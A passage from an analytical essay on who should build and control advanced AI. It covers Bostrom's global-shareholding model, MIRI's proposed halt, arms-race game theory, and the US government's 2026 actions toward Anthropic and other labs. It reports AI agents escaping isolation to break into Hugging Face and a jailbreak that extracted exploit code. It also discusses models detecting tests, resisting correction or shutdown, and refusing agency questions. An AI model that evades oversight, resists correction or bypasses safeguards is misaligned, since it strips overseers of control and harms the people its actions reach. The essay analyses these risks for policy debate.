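Hadshar and Davidson say little about who should own the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. In his main example, an American company called AGI Corp sells shares to individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including America's rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country.

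Anyone can buy the ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Two other classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Founders could receive the 1,000-vote shares. The US government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing a model or developing a more advanced one, but promises not to nationalise it or tax it punitively.

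To make that promise believable, AGI Corp could put some of its data centres abroad. A group of countries might also hold digital keys to its American data centres, so that the centres would shut down if, for example, two-thirds of the countries withheld approval. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the government could help it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. If there were several, the arrangement would look much like today's, except that ownership would be wider and better protected.

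Bostrom claims several advantages over nationalisation. Property and company law have been tested for centuries, while a new government project would need new rules. Investors would pay for the work. Influential people in many countries would lose money if anyone seized or sabotaged the company. A rival government that owned part of it might also feel less need to race. Bostrom accepts that China would probably still build its own AI, but perhaps with less urgency.

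He also argues that his model would be fairer, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own something in equal shares and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

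This comparison covers money better than it covers control. Suppose AGI Corp issued 99 ordinary shares with one vote each for every founder share with 1,000 votes. The founders would own 1 percent of the company and cast about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But the founders would have to agree to that, and they have the most to lose from it. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* rates power concentration as low even in the single-company version, which is hard to accept if the founders keep most of the votes.

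In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom describes the model as a double veto. Both the company and the government have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a state project the government decides alone. The double veto works best with only one company. If one of several companies refuses to build something, another can build it, and only the government's veto is left. Bostrom makes a similar point about harmful products and sees it as a reason to keep the number of companies small.

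The double veto also requires the company and the government to stay independent of each other. But Bostrom agrees with Aschenbrenner that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, which he compares to a military campaign where field commanders have to use their own judgment. His remedies include government officials working inside the company and, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Closer cooperation of this kind makes the two vetoes less independent and so weakens the protection they provide.

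Protecting AGI Corp's investors could make the company harder to stop. Norland's government could not slow Halden down because Halden rented its chips abroad, and Bostrom would deliberately put some of AGI Corp's data centres abroad. The foreign keys partly make up for this, because other countries could use them to shut down the American sites. But those countries would use the keys to defend their investment, and might hesitate to shut the sites down over a safety problem that threatened its value.

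Critics in the LessWrong discussion also doubted that foreigners would trust an American promise. One wrote that, because of Trump, the US government could no longer credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom replied that investors still buy American government bonds at yields that are not high by historical standards. That shows they expect repayment, but a government can respect foreigners' property and still deny them a company's product, as with the order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models but took no one's shares.

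Wei Dai, who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that it would be wrong to confiscate their gains after the fact, since they had followed the rules. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above a trillion dollars. Such a tax would leave the next founder's financial incentive largely intact.

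### The free-market objection

Bostrom's model allows governments to buy shares and enter partnerships. Adam Thierer rejects both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He classes government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation and outright ownership as "hard". He objects to Sanders's plan for a 50 percent public stake, among other examples, and to talks that Trump administration officials reportedly held with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares.

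Thierer argues mainly that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that people find out when many companies try and most of them fail. If the government co-owned the companies, he argues, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, with less information and under more political pressure than investors. He also thinks government control of communications technology has historically threatened free speech. For problems that AI does cause, he prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

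Government shareholdings also give the state a reason to regulate less strictly, because a government that owns half of a company loses money whenever it blocks one of that company's models. This counts against Sanders's plan and, to a lesser degree, against Bostrom's hope that states will invest.

The argument from discovery applies better to chatbots than to self-improving AI. Markets work by trial and error, which requires that people can recover from the errors. A company that releases a bad product loses customers, and other companies learn from the mistake. If a company loses control of a system that is improving itself, there may be no chance to learn. Faster innovation also has drawbacks as well as benefits when the worry is that research will move too fast for people to supervise. Thierer makes a good case against letting officials pick products, but that case does not cover when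 officials should stop a training run.

### Whether more builders mean more chances of disaster

Critics of the several-company model have another argument, which would hold even if the companies did not race. Any attempt to build AGI might produce a system that would escape human control, and more builders would make more attempts, raising the chance that at least one produces such a system. On this argument, a single project that makes few attempts and examines each system carefully would be better.

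The argument against having several builders assumes that one dangerous system does more harm than several safe ones can prevent. Supporters think attack is easier than defence because, for example, releasing an engineered virus takes less effort than protecting everyone from it. Opponents reply that a dangerous system would find it harder to take over if it faced safe systems of similar strength, while one built by a lone project would face none. Having more builders also means more attempts to find a reliable way of making AI safe. If a company found one, it could prove the method worked, and regulators could then require it everywhere. But the company would have to give away a valuable trade secret, which companies seldom do willingly.

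The draws are not fully independent either, because frontier developers use similar training methods and hire each other's staff. A flaw in the usual method could affect all of them. In that case, a sixth company would add less danger than it would if the draws were independent, but it would also be less likely to find a safe method that the others missed.

Each new generation of AI is another chance for something to go wrong, but having more builders does not necessarily mean training more generations. A single project that trained a new generation every two months would train six a year, while five companies that were each allowed one major training run a year would train five. Forethought suggests a similar system, in which a central body has to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. The body would have only a veto, so although some critics would call this centralisation,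 it would not give the body the models that someone planning a coup would need.

If each attempt to build self-improving AI is dangerous enough, even one builder is too many. Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion that his model does not specifically address an AI that tries to take over the world on its own initiative, and that all the governance models share this problem. A member of the technical governance team at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed that all of them share it. The team had proposed a plan to halt AI development before superintelligence, which would deal with the danger by making sure that nobody builds such an AI.

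## The case that no builder could keep control

The MIRI team wants a halt because its members think a government would lose control of superintelligence just as a company would. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares limits the claim to AI built with anything like current techniques. If people build it that way, he writes, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die".

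The two men make no exception for companies that put safety first. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that they want even Safe Superintelligence, started by the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever, to shut down.

Soares puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent over thirty years. These are personal judgements, and nobody knows how to measure the true figure.

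### Why a better builder might not help

An automated training process, rather than an engineer, shapes an AI model's goals by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model behaves as its developers want. Nobody can yet read the model's goals from those numbers. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards what a model does, whatever its reasons, and that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that has only learned to satisfy them could therefore look identical until their situation changed. Testing helps less than it might because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested.

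An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. It could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

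This argument applies no matter who employs the engineers. A government's security powers protect against thieves and spies, but they do not help anyone determine a model's goals.

Events this year gave the argument some support. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. But people then stopped the agents and studied what had gone wrong. MIRI's argument also assumes that nobody would get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Albergotti complains that this claim cannot be disproved. He has a point, since the only direct test would be to build one, but the claim that a superintelligence would be safe has the same problem.

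The most hopeful reply is that AI could do the safety research itself, as Anthropic's agents did on a problem people had set for them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will be enough. They expect early systems to be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, and stronger systems to be dangerous before anyone has solved those problems. Researchers would also need to know that the AI was not misleading them about the results. That is a good reason for doubt, but it does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

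### What MIRI would do instead

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the MIRI team, uses the authors' own judgement to rate four possible futures for their risk of loss of control, misuse, war and lasting dictatorship. They gave the same high rating for loss of control to a US national project and to a world like today's, where companies build AI with little government interference. They expected the project to keep dangerous models away from terrorists better than the companies would, but to carry more risk of war and dictatorship. They rated the risk of loss of control as medium in a world where countries held back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, and as low only under an international halt.

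Barnett and Scher object to Aschenbrenner's plan mainly because so much has to go right. The project must stay ahead of China without starting a war, keep control of its AI, turn that AI into a decisive advantage and then not abuse that advantage. They also think a rushed project would solve only the easiest safety problems, because people need time even to notice the harder ones.

One proposal would start with an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that countries would need to stop dangerous AI work. Countries could build this before they agreed to use it. The halt might last decades, until people had good reason to believe that further development would not end in catastrophe.

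Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for such a halt, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could go on using existing models. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, eventually, action to disrupt their projects.

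The agreement would also ban some research. The people proposing it dislike this but consider it necessary, citing an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit would, after five years, achieve what once took 243 times as much computing, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough.

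A halt would require more of governments than any other plan in this debate. Stopping rivals is the most demanding of a state's powers, and a halt would require using it against every builder in the world, including the state's own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater danger to freedom.

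A more immediate problem is that the draft agreement may already be out of date. The aim was to stop before AI could automate AI research, but Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research. If people could still use existing models freely, those models could do some of the research the agreement bans. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that governments would then have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be more intrusive.

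The idea of banning superintelligence has nonetheless gained political support. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a British MP introduced a bill to do so in September, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called instead for "pacing". In Anthropic's version, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would agree on the levels of ability that call for extra caution. Miotti replies that going slowly towards superintelligence does not remove the danger of reaching it.

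*AI 2040: Plan A* falls between a halt and pacing. In its scenario, the United States and China pause new models in 2029 and then hold AI at the level of top human experts for most of the 2030s, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Superintelligence would come after 2040, once researchers could verify that an AI was honest.

### The Manhattan Trap

A government could reject MIRI's pessimism and still have reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the case for a US project and argues that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

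The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. It also assumes that states understand this advantage and act rationally to protect their own survival. Otherwise, America's rivals might not be racing at all.

But if China accepts both premises, it must see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might then decide that a limited attack on American data centres was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

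- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might hide its progress, but the data centres, power use and supply chains would be too large to conceal.
- China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety, because a larger lead gives a rival more reason to attack before it is too late.

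The conditions that would give one builder a decisive advantage also raise the danger of losing control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. A sudden leap also gives researchers the least time to adapt their safety methods, and a race would push them to hurry. Losing control would also have worse consequences, because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army.

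Even if the project kept control of its AI, it would concentrate power in its own country. The project's leaders could then end the democracy that the state had raced to protect from Chinese dictatorship.

The danger of war is the weakest part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while most politicians see superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely once an intelligence explosion was clearly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to avoid being dominated.

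### Whether states could hold back

Katzke and Futerman think a race between states is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Supporters of racing often treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

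Suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, inspectors would not need to catch every violation for an agreement to work.

But the result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If that score were 12, a state would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman justify the low score by assuming that states want to survive and do not especially want to dominate, which is not true of every government.

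They also give an example in which a state races out of fear. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, so it builds. Inspections that brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent would reverse the decision, so a state in this position has more to gain from a way to check on China than from a faster project.

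Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled the same choice in more detail. In their model, if a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides. If a state that pauses wins, there is none, but pausing makes winning less likely. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. In between, they pause only if they trust each other.

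Most people would presumably rate human extinction as far more than nine times as bad as victory is good. On this model, governments that race either do not believe the 15 percent figure or do not think the catastrophe would be that bad. Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on what they believe about the danger, and argue that official concern has been rising since 2023.

The model also has an unequal case, in which a strong leader pauses while a weaker rival races to overtake it, so two states facing the same danger can sensibly behave differently. But the model cannot settle the argument with MIRI, because it is built on the assumption that enough care solves the problem. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win, and its superintelligence is then always safe.

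### Whether China is racing at all

The argument so far depends on the United States and China both racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think only Washington has promoted the idea of such a race so far. China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it is trying to get there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies in the United States created almost all of the race story, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from it. Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China does not fit a race either.

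Some evidence supports the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a state programme, but the same is true of American companies' plans, and the Chinese government could take over Alibaba's work as easily as the US government could take over OpenAI's.

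If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American crash programme could create the rival it was meant to beat. The United States would then face avoidable risks of losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of its own AI in the rush. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse". When several states disagree about what is safe, the least cautious can decide the outcome for everyone.

The same logic can also reduce the risk. If one state finds a reliable way to control AI and shares it, the others have a strong reason to use it, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research in a similar way. They are less confident about a lasting ban, because better methods may eventually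 let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### When the builder would still matter

Whether the builder's identity matters depends on how hard it is to control a superintelligence. Control might be easy enough that any competent builder would manage it. It might require care, so that a builder who tested thoroughly and took its time would usually succeed where a hasty one failed. Or it might be impossible with foreseeable methods, so that anyone who used them to build a superintelligence would lose control of it.

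Nobody knows the odds of each, but some invented numbers show how they affect the argument.

| How hard control is | Odds | Careful builder loses control | Careless builder loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | Never | Never |
| Depends on care | 50% | 1 time in 5 | 4 times in 5 |
| Out of reach | 20% | Always | Always |
| **Total risk** | | **30%** | **60%** |

Both builders' totals include the 20 percent from the world where control is out of reach. The world where control depends on care adds a fifth of 50 percent for the careful builder, making 30 percent in total, and four fifths of 50 percent for the careless builder, making 60 percent. That world therefore accounts for the whole difference between them. Barnett and Scher themselves allow for something like it, since one of the ways they list that a national project could fail is by rushing even though control is easy.

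People at MIRI would choose much more pessimistic odds. With a 5 percent chance that control is easy, a 15 percent chance that it depends on the builder's care and an 80 percent chance that it is impossible, the risk is 83 percent with a careful builder and 92 percent with a careless one. The choice of builder still matters a little, but anyone who believed those odds would put nearly all their effort into making sure that nobody built self-improving AI.

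The table also assumes that every builder goes ahead. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to make AI safe from the abilities to judge how dangerous it is and to hold back. Even if nobody could make a superintelligence safe, some builders might recognise this and stop.

Suppose, in the first set of odds, that a careful builder facing uncontrollable AI would recognise the danger and stop half the time, and that everyone else would also stop in half of those cases. This would prevent a quarter of the disasters from uncontrollable AI and cut the careful builder's total risk from 30 to 25 percent. If nobody else ever stopped, the risk would stay at 30 percent and the disaster would only come later. In Norland, the company next door would reach the same point about four months after Halden stopped.

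Most builders who say they might stop would do so only if others did too. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Anthropic's offer to slow down has a similar condition. OpenAI has refused to release a finished model, but that is a much smaller step than pausing.

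A government project might be easier to stop in one respect. Barnett and Scher note that if a national project had already merged the American developers, fewer organisations would have to agree to a halt, and the project could switch to building technology to enforce one. But its leaders would first have to admit that the plan they were appointed to carry out was too dangerous, and some would have to give up power.

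A halt could also fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. If a failed halt led to a careless builder going ahead in secret, halting would still be safer than letting a careful builder proceed as long as the halt's chance of failing was below 50 percent on the first set of odds, or below about 90 percent on the more pessimistic set. This comparison leaves out what researchers might learn about control during the halt, which would favour halting, and the delay to medical and economic benefits, which would count against it.

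## Whether a government could take over development

A state project, a halt and a system of supervised companies would all require a government that can control AI developers. That control could be command, where the government directs the research itself, or only a veto, where it can stop a company from taking a particular step, such as releasing a model. The government project that Aschenbrenner forecasts by about 2027 or 2028 would require command. In 2026 the US government used a veto over frontier models for the first time, but it did not direct the research at any company.

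### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Ackerman wants to use against the AI companies, mainly lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets the government demand information from industry. According to the Cairo Review, President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results and details of large computing clusters.

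The Act is less useful for changing a model. According to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service. Regulations under the Act let a supplier refuse an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a Claude without restrictions. If that argument had failed, the Pentagon would have obtained that product, but Anthropic's managers would still have decided what to train next.

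The government would probably need a new law to seize a company outright. The 1950 Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use, so Ackerman's plan to give the owners nothing would very likely fail in court.

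Export controls are quicker to use because Congress has already delegated the power to impose them. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so a developer may need a licence to share it with some of its own staff. The government can use these controls to restrict access to a model, but not to compel a company to build one.

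As a customer, the government can also insist on certain terms, refuse to buy, or exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. A company with enough other customers can reject the terms and give up the contract.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced that September by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Cairo Review found the same words in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and interprets them as an early sign of contingency planning.

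Congress has not enacted S. 2938, and its nationalisation clause would only commission a plan. The duty to hand over weights could matter more. It would cover even companies that had only begun a training run, so a developer could not escape it by keeping its best model in-house, as Halden did in Norland.

### What a takeover would cost

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, 51 percent of the shares would cost about $890 billion, more than half of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for its entire annual budget. A buyer would normally have to offer more than the market price. The $8.9 billion that the US government paid for its stake of about 10 percent in Intel would buy about half a percent of Anthropic.

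Buying one developer would also leave the others free to continue. OpenAI was seeking new funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, so the government would have to separate it from Google's data centres and products or buy those too.

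The price of a takeover would fall if investors lost faith in the companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalization in that case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that both companies' founders set out to protect the world from reckless corporations and then built corporations that put investors first. Three months after the essay was published, however, investors were buying Anthropic's shares in record amounts. The government could push the price down by blocking a company's products, but the courts might then have to decide whether it owed the owners compensation for the value it had destroyed.

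A government could instead try to build its own developer. Raising the money would be less difficult than using it to catch up with the leading companies. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), write that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany's $114 billion defence budget, and has offered researchers over $100 million each. Yet it still has not caught up. The United States could afford a programme of that size, since $125 billion is about a twelfth of the Pentagon's budget request. But Meta started with data centres, engineers and years of experience in AI, all of which a new government agency would have to acquire.

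So far the government has spent on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. Meta spends that much on chips in less than two and a half days. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood responded to a Vanderbilt University proposal, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, with a critique of the same name. He argues that the public sector cannot create its own version of what the AI industry has built. He thinks more federal money would not fix the public sector's shortage of skilled people, and adds that the industry itself grew out of software that companies, universities and governments had developed together.

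The government relies on the companies for some of its computing power. In June, Anthropic promised it "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The American military began using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in 2024. Two years later, the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on keeping its exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)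 called the government's written justification "slim".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a California court found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

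The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two courts reached opposite results even though neither thought Anthropic had a bad motive. The law in the California case applies only if the supplier has a bad motive. The majority in Washington held that the second law requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate while soldiers' lives depended on it.

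Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

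For now the Pentagon can use its power as a customer to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It had also wanted to decide how the military could use Claude, but did not get that power. Anthropic kept its restrictions, its weights and its staff.

The government had blacklisted Anthropic without finding a substitute for it, and other parts of the government still wanted the company's help. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to assist.

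### From voluntary review to a veto

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, using tests that could be secret. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) quotes a clause saying that this part of the order did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

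Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. A law firm's guide for clients, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

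Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code for an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic said that if the government applied this standard to everyone, new releases would essentially stop across the industry (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

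The controls lasted less than three weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos again. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

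Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. It would report serious failures of its safeguards quickly and set up teams to work on "shared government priorities". The order did not produce all of this, since the company already cooperated with government testers. But it had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report mentioned in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A government that can stop a company's sales can bargain for some say over its people and computers, even where no law lets it command them.

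OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and officials approved a wider release on 8 July. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, wrote that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay makes that cost harder to recover.

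In early August the administration finished a voluntary framework for these reviews, presented it to the leading companies at the White House and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported some of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework apparently covers closed models that are both state of the art and risky for national security, though someone familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

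Under one reported rule, the government would hold the model in a secure environment during the review of up to 30 days and limit company employees' use of it. That would interrupt any research the model was doing on its successor. But companies submit models when they are nearly ready for launch, and by then a model may already have spent months on that research. A developer that never meant to release a model would have no reason to submit it.

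*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a model, but objects to his doing so in secret and under rules that Congress didn't write. He could then give one political party early access, or hold back a rival of a company his family had invested in. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that the government must disclose and courts can review. A veto already raises some of the dangers of concentrated power that critics expect from a state project.

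### Shares, promises and deadlines

In June, Trump also said that the public might own part of the leading AI companies. The Intel purchase was a precedent, but by early December the government had not announced a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, despite the reported talks with both. A minority stake would not let officials choose what a company trained unless the shares came with special rights.

In September the government turned away from tighter control. On the 29th, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises that Trump called "morally binding". Each company would monitor its models, keep an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have its board review the results. Basu summarises the terms as "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only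 a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

A few days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the head of the consumer protection agency, a Pentagon under secretary and the government's personnel chief. The force will write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of its duties involve running a laboratory.

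On 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines for the accord's commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Independent board committees will aim to review compliance by the same January date. These commitments cover activity inside the companies, which a veto over releases does not. But the companies choose the auditors and write the standards, and the accord gives the government no power to stop a training run.

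### Militaries as customers

No military is publicly known to train a frontier model. The Pentagon bought access to Anthropic's Claude, then turned to other suppliers. One of them, OpenAI, signed a contract for classified systems in the same week that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The NSA used Mythos with help from its maker's engineers. Armed forces train smaller systems for jobs such as recognising targets, but those are not the general models that can carry out AI research.

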